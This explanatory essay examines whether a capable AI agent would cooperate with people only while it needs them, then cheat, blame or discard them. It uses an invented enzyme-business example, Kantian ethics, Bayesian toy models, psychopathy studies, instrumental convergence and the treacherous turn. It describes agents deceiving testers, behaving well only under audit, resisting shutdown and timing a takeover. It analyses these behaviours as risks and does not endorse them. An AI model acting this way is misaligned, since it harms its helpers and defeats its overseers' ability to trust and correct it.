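# The concern that a capable AI would use people and discard them when it no longer needs them

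## What it would mean for an AI to use people and then drop them

An AI system that pursues a goal over a long period will usually need people for part of the work. It may need their money, labor or signatures, or just their permission to keep running. Writers on AI risk often worry that such a system would treat its helpers well only as long as it needed them, then cheat them, abandon them or do worse. This is part of a larger concern that researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no practical way to regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, reports that opinion on this larger risk varies greatly, with some experts finding it implausible and others taking it seriously, up to and including human extinction.

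This report uses one invented example throughout. A company puts an AI agent in charge of developing an enzyme that breaks down waste plastic and building a business on it. The project will take years, and at the start the agent has no money, no body and no legal standing. It persuades an investor to fund the early work in return for a share of future profits. It hires a laboratory technician to run the experiments and promises her a bonus and a permanent post if the enzyme works. It also retains a lawyer, who obtains the permits and puts her name and professional licence behind documents the agent drafted. Four years later, the business pays for itself, robots run the experiments and other software handles the filings. The agent no longer needs any of the three people. Whether it has used them and dropped them depends on how it now handles the profit share, the promised post and the lawyer's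 reputation.

An AI has already used people in a way that resembles the first half of that story. In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI research startup, gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and internet access and had it run a shop in San Francisco, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). People still had to sign the lease and help with permits, according to SFist (2026). Luna posted job listings, held telephone interviews and hired two full-time workers. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the startup's explanation that Luna "knew that she needed them". Luna did not tell the applicants up front that their boss would be an AI.

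By August Luna had fired one of its staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the worker kept arriving late. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended letting the worker go only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the startup reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

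To discard someone, in the sense that matters here, is to stop honouring her interests or agreed claims because she is no longer useful. A dismissal for lateness doesn't meet that definition, and Luna still needed shop staff. It also had little power to cheat them, because Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). The shop shows that an agent can recruit people to do what it can't, but it offers almost no evidence about how an agent behaves once it can do that work itself. The forgotten policy is also a fair example of a problem Bengio and colleagues described in February 2026, when they judged that agents still lost track of their progress on long tasks. They added that the length of task an agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the idea of an agent carrying out a years-long project is an assumption about later systems.

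### How bad "discard" can be

In the mildest form, the agent stops replying. Suppose the lawyer writes to ask how a regulator received her filings, and the agent never answers. If it has paid her and the work is over, the job has ended normally and nobody has wronged her. But the agent has discarded her if she still had a claim on it, for instance because it had agreed to warn her of any trouble with documents that carry her name.

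Broken promises about money come next. The technician doesn't get the promised bonus or job. The investor discovers that the agent has moved the patents into a new company in which he holds no shares. These losses are serious, but courts regularly handle similar cases.

It is nastier for the agent to blame the person it is dropping, because it then uses that person one last time. Suppose a regulator discovers a falsified safety test. The agent falsified it, but the lawyer signed the filing, and the agent controls the records the regulator will see. She may lose her licence or go to prison over something she knew nothing about.

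Further along, people lose the power to object at all. The investor's votes stop counting, and the company finds that it can no longer switch the agent off or change its instructions. Writers on AI risk usually discuss this on the scale of whole societies. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" for a situation in which AIs rather than humans determine what happens in the world. He says defeat could mean killing people or merely "containing" them so that they cannot interfere, which are very different fates for the technician.

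In the most extreme case, she dies. The agent might kill her because she could expose it or shut it down, or as a side effect of using up something she needs to live. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses this extreme in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it, he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie and steal whenever that benefits it and to be indifferent to whether anyone, including its own programmers, lives or dies.

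Evidence about one part of this range is a poor guide to another. An agent needs far greater abilities to overpower a society than to withhold a bonus, which takes only control of a bank account. It might also be willing to withhold the bonus but not to overpower the society. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that AIs "would discard us" unless its author specifies which loss they mean and how many people would suffer it.

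### Agents, goals and training

Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its surroundings to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. Many current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to work with language. Luna runs on one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Software around the model lets it plan, browse the web or pay a bill.

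Developers first train such a model to predict text, and from this it learns a great deal about the world and about how people write and behave. They then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever received a high score. The score may come from people who rate its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

A system can earn its score by doing something other than what its developers wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that researchers trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned instead to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the human supervisors rewarded it. A system is misaligned when it acts on goals other than those its developers or users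 intended. The claw example is harmless, but in the enzyme business, the owners might score the agent on quarterly reports that please them, and the agent might learn to produce pleasing reports. Fair treatment of the technician would then matter only so far as it showed up in a report.

Whether an agent is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. If the owners order the agent to cheat the lawyer, an agent that obeys is doing what they intended, and they are at fault. Bengio and colleagues also allow "misaligned" to mean in conflict with the intentions of society as a whole, and the obedient agent is misaligned by that standard. The worry about discarded helpers is mainly about harm that nobody ordered.

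A goal-directed system chooses its actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and changes them when it finds a better way to reach that outcome. Karnofsky's example in the Cold Takes essay is the chess computer Deep Blue, which worked out where each possible move might lead and favoured moves that fitted a plan for checkmate. He then imagines an assistant with a web browser and some access to a bank account, told to buy a great television for a great price. It has many more options than a chess program. It can write to sellers and haggle, and in principle it can also deceive them or exploit a security flaw in a website.

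The clause about changing course is the important part of the definition for the technician. A goal-directed agent will reconsider paying her once it no longer needs her, while a program that pays her monthly by routine will continue. People disagree about how far today's language models are goal-directed in this sense. Byrnes argues that any AI able to found and staff companies for years must get that ability either from searching for actions that bring about a desired future or from imitating skilled people, and that present language models rely almost entirely on imitation. Commenters on his post objected that developers now use a growing share of reinforcement learning to train these models, which weakens the claim.

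An AI would not need malice to use people and then drop them. Deep Blue gave up pawns when doing so helped it win. Karnofsky argues that deception and manipulation become a risk when they are "logical 'moves'" toward whatever the system is aiming for, even if it feels no hostility.

An AI also doesn't need to be conscious to use people and drop them. The Cold Takes essay points out that poker-playing programs already mislead human opponents, and that one can establish this without knowing whether the programs experience anything. Ngo and colleagues treat situational awareness the same way. The term refers to a system's ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. Researchers can test for this ability in behaviour, and the definition doesn't mention consciousness. So the enzyme agent could register that the technician no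 longer matters to its plan, and act on that, without feeling anything about her. Care doesn't require consciousness either, since here it means the weight that an agent's choices give to people's interests for their own sake, whether or not the people are useful.

### A simple rule for keeping faith

Some arithmetic helps to show how these pieces interact. The rule below is a made-up illustration. It comes from no study, and its numbers are invented. The agent keeps faith with the technician as long as

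b − c + pL + wh ≥ 0

Here b is the value of her further help to the agent's goal, and c is what the agent gives up to keep her, including the bonus and the post. p is the chance that dropping her brings some penalty, and L is the agent's loss if it does. That loss might come from a lawsuit, a shutdown, or other people refusing to deal with the agent once they hear of it. w is the agent's care for her, and h is the harm she would suffer. The sum compares keeping her with dropping her. Keeping her is worth b − c to the agent. Dropping her brings an average loss of pL, plus wh, which is the harm to her weighted by how much it counts in the agent's choices.

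Early in the project, only she can run the experiments, and the owners watch closely. Suppose b = 10, c = 4, p = 0.5 and L = 20, and the agent doesn't care about her at all, so w = 0. The sum is 10 − 4 + 10 + 0 = 16, and she is safe. Four years later, robots do nearly everything she did, and the only record of the promise is on a server that the agent runs. Now b = 1 and p = 0.05, so the sum is 1 − 4 + 1 + 0 = −2, and the agent drops her.

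The AI's goal and its indifference to her are the same in both years, and only her position has changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme version of this a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed.

With these numbers, she is in danger only when both her usefulness and the chance of punishment have fallen. If b falls to 1 while p stays at 0.5, the sum is still 7. It is also 7 if p falls to 0.05 while b stays at 10. Someone could protect her without making her useful again by raising the chance of punishment from 5% to 15%, which brings the late sum back to zero.

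Even a little care also protects her. Let w = 0.1, so that a harm to her counts a tenth as much as an equal loss to the agent's goal, and let h = 50, a ruinous harm. The late sum becomes −2 + 5 = 3, and the agent keeps her. At w = 0.04 the sum would be zero. But weak care protects her only in some cases. If she stands to lose only a bonus, with h = 10, the sum is −2 + 1 = −1 and the same agent cheats her of it. If keeping her sets the goal back by 10 instead of 4, the sum is −3 even when she faces ruin. Such an agent might spare people from disaster when doing so sets its goal back only a little, and still break its promises to them.

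In the early years, the agent that cares a little and the agent that does not care at all both keep her, with sums of 21 and 16 respectively. Because both make the same choice, telling honest help from conditional help is a separate problem.

A rule that the agent will not break is not part of this calculation. An agent that never goes back on a signed promise pays the bonus however b and p change. An enormous L can't represent such a rule, because L is multiplied by p, and the product is zero when nobody will find out. Byrnes thinks the kind of training he worries about replaces the rule with a penalty in this way, turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". The agent would then have appeared to follow a rule when it only had a large pL.

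One can accept the arithmetic and still reach almost any conclusion about real systems, because its variables have no agreed values. People disagree about how long humans will stay useful to a capable AI, whether anyone could still punish it after power had shifted, how much it would care about humans after training, and whether it would follow any rules when nobody could check.

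## How this differs from honest help

Honest assistants also use people and stop contacting them once the work is done. Someone's scheduling agent finds a plumber, agrees on a price, pays him when the tap is fixed and never contacts him again, and nobody would say it had wronged him. From the outside, the enzyme agent's dealings with its technician could look much the same. It hires her, she does the work, and one day it stops calling. Ending a relationship that is no longer useful can't be the objectionable part, so the difference between the two agents must be something else.

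### Using someone and merely using someone

Immanuel Kant drew the best-known version of the distinction in 1785. His Formula of Humanity tells us to treat people "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because, as Samuel Kerstein points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food, and neither is wrong. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. Kant thought the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing, and on one common reading that is because the lender doesn't know what it is.

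Philosophers still disagree about what "merely" adds. Derek Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, tied it to a person's attitude. He gave the example of a gangster who regards most people as mere tools and would injure them whenever that benefited him. When the gangster buys coffee, he treats the seller as he would treat a vending machine. He would steal from her if it were worth the trouble, but it isn't, so he pays. Parfit concludes that the gangster has the wrong attitude to the seller but does nothing wrong in paying her.

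People can also harm someone without treating her merely as a means. In the 1930s, bandits held up a boat on a Chinese river with Parfit's mother aboard. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit says that although they robbed her, they did not treat her merely as a means, because a moral belief limited what they would do to her.

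Whether an agent discards someone, as defined earlier, depends on how it treats them, such as whether the technician gets her bonus. An agent is a conditional cooperator because of its attitude, which is to treat people well only while this serves its own goal. It could keep that attitude for its whole working life and never discard anybody, just as the gangster might pay for coffee every morning until he dies. Parfit was asking whether the gangster acts wrongly, but the coffee seller has a more practical need to know what he will do once stealing is worth the trouble.

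Parfit argues that whether we treat someone merely as a means depends partly on "what we would have done, if the facts had been different". He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever method gives the best data, however much it hurts the animals, while the other uses only painless methods, although she knows they work less well. If the first scientist happens to run a painless experiment, she is still treating her animals merely as a means, because she would hurt them as soon as it became slightly more convenient. Someone who watched only that experiment could not tell the two scientists apart.

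A definition based on "mere tools" doesn't cover every cheat, though. Kerstein imagines a false promiser who would never murder the lender's family, and who would not have made the promise if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. This borrower has some concern for the lender, so he doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, but by Kant's standard he is still merely using him. The same is true of an AI that cares enough about the technician to spare her from ruin, but not enough to pay the bonus it promised her. A test for honest help therefore has to cover whether the AI keeps its promises as well as whether it cares.

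### The marks of honest help

Parfit quotes the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that people can agree to something only if they have "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". It follows that in honest help, the helper knows what her help is for and can leave or object. The cases of the painless scientist and the bandits suggest that her interests also limit what the agent will do to her, even when this makes its goal harder to reach. Kant's example of the lying borrower suggests that agreed terms should still hold after she stops being useful.

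Hiring the plumber clearly meets every condition for honest help, though the enzyme project is harder to judge. The plumber knew he was fixing a tap and could have turned the job down. The agent would not have sent him into a flooded room with live wires to save ten dollars, and it paid his bill.

One difference is whether people know what their work is for. The technician doesn't need to see the whole business plan. But if the agent films her hands all day to train the robots that will replace her, and tells her the cameras are there for safety, she can't agree to train her replacement because she doesn't know she is doing it. Luna didn't tell job applicants it was an AI, which was a milder failure of the same kind.

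Complete openness would be too much to ask. Kerstein describes young men lost in the Rocky Mountains who secretly follow an experienced hiker down because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. The hiker never gets to choose whether to help them, but many people would find it implausible that they wronged him. Parfit defends a lie that keeps the listener from being murdered, arguing that she would consent to it if she could. The technician's case is different because the truth about the cameras would probably change her answer, or at least her price. A sensible version of the mark is that the helper knows whatever would affect whether she helps.

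Whether an agent has kept its word to someone it no longer needs depends on what it promised. The technician's bonus falls due in the fourth year, when robots already run the experiments, and an honest agent pays it then. She did her part first, relying on the promise. If her contract had said that the post would end once robots could do the work, and she had signed it knowing how soon that might be, the agent could let her go without breaking its word. If it offered her a "permanent" post that it always expected to cancel, it made the kind of lying promise Kant described. An honest agent can also fail to pay, for example because the business has run out of cash, so a single broken promise does not prove dishonesty.

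The helper's interests have to count separately, because a person can know the terms, be free to refuse, and still get a bad deal. Kerstein discusses a mother who can't afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave. She understands the offer and would be no worse off for refusing it, but many people still think he would be merely using her. Similarly, the enzyme agent might learn that the technician is deep in debt and offer her double pay to work with a solvent that damages the lungs, because installing proper ventilation would delay the project by a week. She knows the danger, she can say no, and the agent will pay on time, but its offer still lacks this mark of honest help. The lawyer depends on this mark too, since nobody thinks to put in a contract that the agent won't blame her for its own falsified safety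 test.

An honest agent does not have to put its helpers first, and it may still close the laboratory. In Parfit's view, it is enough that some significant moral constraint governs how we treat a person.

The ability to leave or object comes from the same idea of consent. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Kerstein also discusses, thinks a person can consent to being used only if she could prevent it by refusing, which nobody can do with a mugger. This goes too far as a general right of veto. Parfit imagines rescuers at an earthquake who can save either a stranger's life or your leg, and he thinks they may save the stranger whether or not you consent. In a company, the investor and the technician may want opposite things, and the agent can't give both of them a veto. It can let each of them withdraw their own help on the agreed terms and complain to someone with the power to act. If the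 lawyer can reach the owners and the regulator only through messages the agent relays, she can complain only to the agent.

A person may never learn that an agent was ready to override their refusal. In another of Kerstein's cases, a salesman wants the latest sales leads and tells his office manager that he will reveal her sexuality to their colleagues unless she fetches them. She thinks he is joking, since nearly everyone already knows and company policy entitles him to the leads, so she gets them for him. She agreed freely, though he was ready to force her. The enzyme agent might likewise keep a file on the lawyer's past mistakes in case she ever refuses to sign, and she would never hear of it unless she refused.

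Pauline Kleingeld (2020) looks for the difference in the reasoning of the agent who uses someone. As Kerstein reports her definition, an agent uses a person merely as a means unless it makes the use conditional on that person's genuine consent as a matter of moral principle. An agent that always asks the lawyer's permission, but only because unwilling lawyers do poor work and sometimes sue, would fail this test. The owners could find out today whether the technician knows what the cameras are for, but they would have much more trouble finding out what the agent would do if she refused or if it no longer needed her.

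### Why good conduct in the early years proves so little

Suppose one of the owners thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is a conditional cooperator and an 80% chance that it is honest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells him what to make of each thing he sees it do:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a conditional cooperator would do this ÷ chance that an honest agent would do this)

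A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. While the project needs the technician, both kinds of agent have good reason to treat her well, so suppose both do so 99% of the time. The fraction in brackets is then 1. Each good act multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred of them give the owner no evidence about the thing he is worried about, and the chance is still 20%.

That result depends on the two rates being equal. If a conditional cooperator behaved well only 98% of the time, a hundred good acts in a row would lower the chance to about 8%. A long record can therefore help rule out a careless schemer, but it does much less to rule out a capable one, which understands as well as the owner does that the project needs the technician.

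Now suppose the company stops needing a small supplier to whom it still owes a final payment, and the agent believes that nobody will ever check. Assume an honest agent would pay in 95% of such cases, allowing for mistakes and empty accounts, and a conditional cooperator would pay in 10%. Whether the agent pays is then better evidence of which type it is than the hundred observations before it. If it pays, the chance that it is a conditional cooperator falls from 20% to about 2.6%, and if it doesn't, the chance rises to about 82%.

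The agent must believe that nobody will check, because a likely penalty can make even an indifferent agent behave well. If the owners audit every payment to former suppliers, a conditional cooperator will pay every supplier. Under close supervision, an agent will mostly keep behaving well toward people who are no longer useful to it, so its behaviour provides little evidence of its motives.

The agent might also realise that the situation is staged. Suppose a conditional cooperator that recognises a test pays 90% of the time. A payment then lowers the owner's estimate that the agent is a conditional cooperator only from 20% to about 19%. Ten passed tests of this kind would lower it to about 13%, and he could learn far more from one case the agent took to be real. If he thinks a conditional cooperator is equally likely to have seen through the test or been fooled by it, one payment lowers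 his estimate to about 12%. These numbers are invented, and experiments on real models would have to supply better ones, but whatever the numbers are, evidence helps only to the extent that the two kinds of agent would act differently.

An AI that helps honestly and one that helps only while it needs people might act the same in tests. Holden Karnofsky gives two reasons for this in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes. He names one after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed clean while testers caught many of his competitors. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career. Karnofsky imagines researchers who adjust an AI's training and then notice fewer deceptive acts. The change may have made the AI less deceptive, or it may have made the AI better at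 deceiving the researchers or at judging when they would catch it.

The other reason is named after King Lear, who hands his kingdom to two daughters. They flatter him while he is deciding how to divide it and show their contempt once he has given up the throne. Karnofsky worries that an AI may behave well while people can modify it or shut it down, and differently once they can't.

The two problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. With Armstrong, the record was false. The enzyme agent has an Armstrong problem if it has been skimming money from the investor since the first year and hiding it, and a good enough auditor could catch it. In a case like Lear's, the record may be completely accurate, so an auditor could confirm every payment to the technician over four years and still have no idea what the agent will do in the fifth.

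Karnofsky compares the Lear problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught this partly by testing cars under road conditions. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test on an AI that might take over a society, because the test would have to give it a real chance to do so. Smaller betrayals are safer to test for. An agent's owners can let it finish its dealings with one minor supplier unsupervised, risking at most an unpaid bill. But the result would be weaker evidence of how the agent would act with everything at stake.

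For the Armstrong problem, Karnofsky suggests randomised audits and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI is doing from its internal workings instead of its behaviour. He adds that if audits were common enough, an AI that had learned to be honest only when it might get caught would still be useful, but the Lear problem would remain. If researchers could detect deception reliably, they could ask an AI what it would do with power. They could also simulate chances to seize power during training and penalise the AI for taking them, although this might only teach it to spot simulations.

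Dividing agents into two types also leaves some out. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, based only on interviews and a work trial. Some applicants are saints, some are schemers, and others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, even when it harms him later. A sycophantic enzyme agent might promise the technician a permanent post to please her, without any plan to keep or break the promise, and she could still lose the job.

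### The comparison with human manipulators

People sometimes treat others well only while it benefits them, and writers on AI often compare AI to such people, as Steven Byrnes does with the phrase "ruthless sociopath". Psychologists study two overlapping traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, that match parts of this pattern. *What is malevolence?*, a primer on such traits, describes Machiavellian tactics as strategically using others for one's own ambitious goals without regard for their welfare. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals. Both traits come in degrees, and most of the research concerns ordinary people who score high on a questionnaire.

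The closest human match to the conditional cooperator comes from work on Machiavellianism. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* describes an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and someone else, with and without the threat of retaliation. In the terms of the enzyme example, those high in Machiavellianism responded to the chance of a penalty. They gave the least when nobody could punish them and substantially more when somebody could.

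Usefulness also seems to matter. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes, then play a surprise game in which each could keep $3 or pass it to a partner, who would receive double. Students passed the money on in 66% of decisions. Those who scored higher on the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy were less likely to pass it to partners who had often interrupted them, or with whom they had found nothing in common. The researchers interpreted this as selective defection against people who seemed of low value. That is plausible, but the students may just have been annoyed at being interrupted.

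In the same study, students who had talked for ten minutes could not guess better than chance which of their partners would keep the money. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* summarises a theory by Linda Mealey that would explain why a manipulator might mimic kindness. In this theory, callous people weigh what they stand to gain and lose, and they pretend to behave well when open cheating would bring no immediate gain. The technician has four years to judge, which is a better basis than ten minutes of small talk, but throughout those years a conditional cooperator would have every reason to behave well.

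Other results fit less well. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people high in callous psychopathy made lower offers to strangers even when the stranger could punish them, which looks more like a general lack of fairness than a calculated one. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants lost no real money by making low offers.

In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) had 60 male students with high or low psychopathy scores play 40 rounds of a game for real money, at a cent per point. Each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both do badly if both betray. The researchers expected the high scorers to betray more often, but they betrayed a cooperating partner, or opened with a betrayal, 42% of the time, against 45% for the low scorers, a difference that could easily be chance.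 It would be a stretch to say that the high scorers were hiding their nature, because the low scorers also betrayed often. Still, counting unprovoked betrayals would not have identified the callous players.

The clearer difference was in retaliation. High scorers hit back after 78% of their partner's betrayals and low scorers after 68%. Balbuena and colleagues think revenge probably explains this, although they did not interview the players about their motives. An AI that drops people because they have become useless does not need revenge as a motive, though a model trained on human writing might learn some spite from it.

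A manipulative AI also need not be impulsive, and it would be harder to catch if it weren't. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites evidence that impulsive people are much more likely to betray a partner, and *What is malevolence?* counts impulsiveness as an obstacle to gaining and keeping power. Many human manipulators give themselves away because they can't wait, but an AI able to run a four-year project can presumably put off a betrayal for that long.

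High Machiavellians also try to depend less on their romantic partners, and *Perceptions of Close Relationship Through the Machiavellians´ Dark Glasses* traces this to distrust and a fear of rejection. The enzyme agent might also reduce its dependence on the technician, but it could do so simply because robots are cheaper. An honest agent might buy the same robots, so the owners can learn very little about the agent's honesty from the purchase alone.

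A human manipulator also has limits that an AI may not share. He gets tired and old, he can go to prison, and however rich he becomes, he will need a doctor one day. He will always need other people, even after he has finished with a particular one. A company can also run many copies of the same AI, and if they all have the same disposition, good behaviour from a hundred copies is closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. But copying also makes an AI easier to check. Developers can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, such as whether it still needs the technician. No one can do that with a human manager, and it would be a very good way to find an AI that cooperates only while it needs people, as long as the AI didn't realise it was being tested.

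## The view that a capable goal-directed AI would do this by default

Some writers on AI risk think that any sufficiently capable goal-directed AI will treat people well only while this serves its goal, unless its developers find a way to make it do otherwise. They don't believe that anyone has found one, so they would consider the owner who put the chance of a conditional cooperator at 20% far too trusting. They say that an AI would discard people "by default" because they expect this to happen without a fix, but they may still think that a fix exists.

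### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014. Both pointed out that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do so if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to survive. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will expect fewer of them if somebody rewrites it to want none, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. Agents also have a reason to acquire money, energy, computing power and information, which help with almost any goal.

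Bostrom combines this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis counters the natural objection that a very intelligent AI would stop cheating people because it would see that cheating them is wrong, since the AI might see this and still want only paperclips.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom says that in many situations this AI would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. He adds that people might be threats to it and are certainly physical resources.

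A helper is better off than other resources because her work is worth more to the AI than her atoms. But the enzyme agent keeps its technician for the same reasons it rents a server, and only as long as using her is the most efficient way to get the job done. The same would be true of an agent with a different goal, such as calculating pi.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn explains why people might not see an AI grabbing resources while they can still switch it off. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines developers who keep an AI in a closed test environment and will release it only if it proves cooperative. If the AI has a goal they would dislike and understands its position, it will work out that cooperating is the way to get released. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so the developers see a steadily improving record, and it acts against them only once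 they can't stop it.

An example with invented numbers shows how an agent could cooperate at first and try to take control later while pursuing the same goal. Suppose that working under its owners' terms is worth 60 to the agent's goal, complete control of the business is worth 100, and a failed attempt to take control is worth 0. If an attempt has a chance q of succeeding, it is worth 100q on average, so the agent does better to cooperate while q is below 0.6. In the first year q might be 0.05, making an attempt worth 5, and six years later it might be 0.9, making an attempt worth 90. If the agent expects q to keep rising, it may wait even after q passes 0.6, unless it thinks the owners are about to replace it.

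Tarsney proves a general result of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability. If one position would let such an agent do better than another whatever it wanted, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the better position. The only exceptions are agents that value every outcome equally. How much risk an agent accepts depends on what it already has. If the owners' terms in the example were worth 95 instead of 60, the agent would need a 95% chance of success before it made an attempt.

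The agent could cheat the technician years before it could defeat its owners. But if it was waiting for a bigger opportunity, it would have good reason to pay her, because a complaint from her might prompt an investigation. It might therefore treat former helpers scrupulously for a long time before turning against a whole society.

Bostrom also describes how an AI could turn on people without deceiving them first. The AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way it knows to do this is to do good work. Then it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Searching the AI for a hidden plan earlier would have found nothing, because it didn't have one yet.

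### Byrnes's argument from how an AI gets its abilities

Instrumental convergence is a claim about goal-directed agents, so it is unclear how far it applies to language models that learned mostly by copying people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes argues that superintelligent AI will be dangerously goal-directed even if today's models are not.

He grants that it would be strange to expect a random object to be ruthless. Nearly all random objects are more like a clod of dirt, which isn't ruthless because it isn't intelligent. But an AI that can spend years building up companies or invent new sciences is not a random object. Random actions would practically never produce such results, so something must explain how the AI finds the actions that do.

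Byrnes accepts only two explanations. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it searches for actions that will bring about a future it wants, which he calls consequentialism.

Byrnes argues that outcome search makes an AI ruthless because designers built these algorithms to find whatever scores best, by any available means. He claims that people who worked with reinforcement learning and planning systems in the 2010s, before language models took over, would say such systems were ruthless by default when they worked at all. The known examples are mostly comic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Byrnes expects worse results from a superintelligent AI. Given the objective that it's good for a particular person to be happy, it would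 maximise the probability of that happiness, perhaps by drugging the person against their will.

Byrnes concedes that current language models are not ruthless by default. He regards them as imitators, and a system that copies people picks up their restraint along with their skills, since most of those people are not ruthless.

Byrnes doesn't think imitation can produce superintelligence, though. Since the Pleistocene, people have invented language, science and a $100 trillion economy without examples to copy. An AI that could do the same would be enormously valuable, so he expects researchers to keep working until they have one. They might build a new kind of AI that relies on outcome search, or find a way to make language models rely on it. He thinks a new kind of AI is more likely, but he expects it to be ruthless either way.

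One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that people pursue outcomes well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent. He is working on the problem and thinks a solution probably exists. The example of humans is therefore compatible with his claim about what AI would do by default, but it is also good evidence that an agent can be very capable without being ruthless.

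Other commenters asked how he knew there were only two explanations. He replied that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a fair description of the field, but it doesn't rule out methods nobody has thought of. One commenter pointed out that people learn a lot from random observations that surprise them, which looks like neither imitation nor dangerous outcome search.

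Several commenters hoped that, because reinforcement learning comes after imitation, the more goal-directed system it produces might keep the human-like values it began with. One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that training a model's character, and continuing that training as it learned, would produce AIs that are simply nice, though he was more nervous about superintelligence. He also expected a model to interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do, so that learning might reinforce those values.

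Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that for the models to have invented whole new sciences, they would have to keep updating their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would compound, so they would need some objective test of success, which again means outcome search. Over the centuries, what they had learned from people would make up a smaller and smaller share of what drives them, until their niceness was gone.

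Nobody is in the box to correct the models, but developers outside it can keep adding any training they like. If they devote a tenth of all new training to character, that share will stay at a tenth however long the training goes on, although nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough. The dilution argument is therefore more convincing for AIs that learn alone for a very long time than for an agent whose owners have watched it work on an enzyme for four years.

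Another commenter thought that developers could select against hidden ruthlessness, much as friends and partners do. He said that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them when he could get away with it, he would have fewer deep friendships, because people are good at reading each other. Developers can see everything an AI does, run experiments on it and look inside it. Byrnes doubts that this would help much. He thinks that most people find lying draining because it upsets them, and that an AI without such feelings would find it easy. If developers detected scheming inside a model, he would expect a new model trained the same way to scheme too. If they trained the model until the signs disappeared, they might only have taught it to hide them.

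He said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained an AI by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation first, and it turned out not to be ruthless. In February 2026 he claimed that language models can't go far beyond their human training data, which new results could disprove. Even then, an optimist would have to show that the models had gone far beyond that data without outcome search.

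### Yudkowsky and Soares

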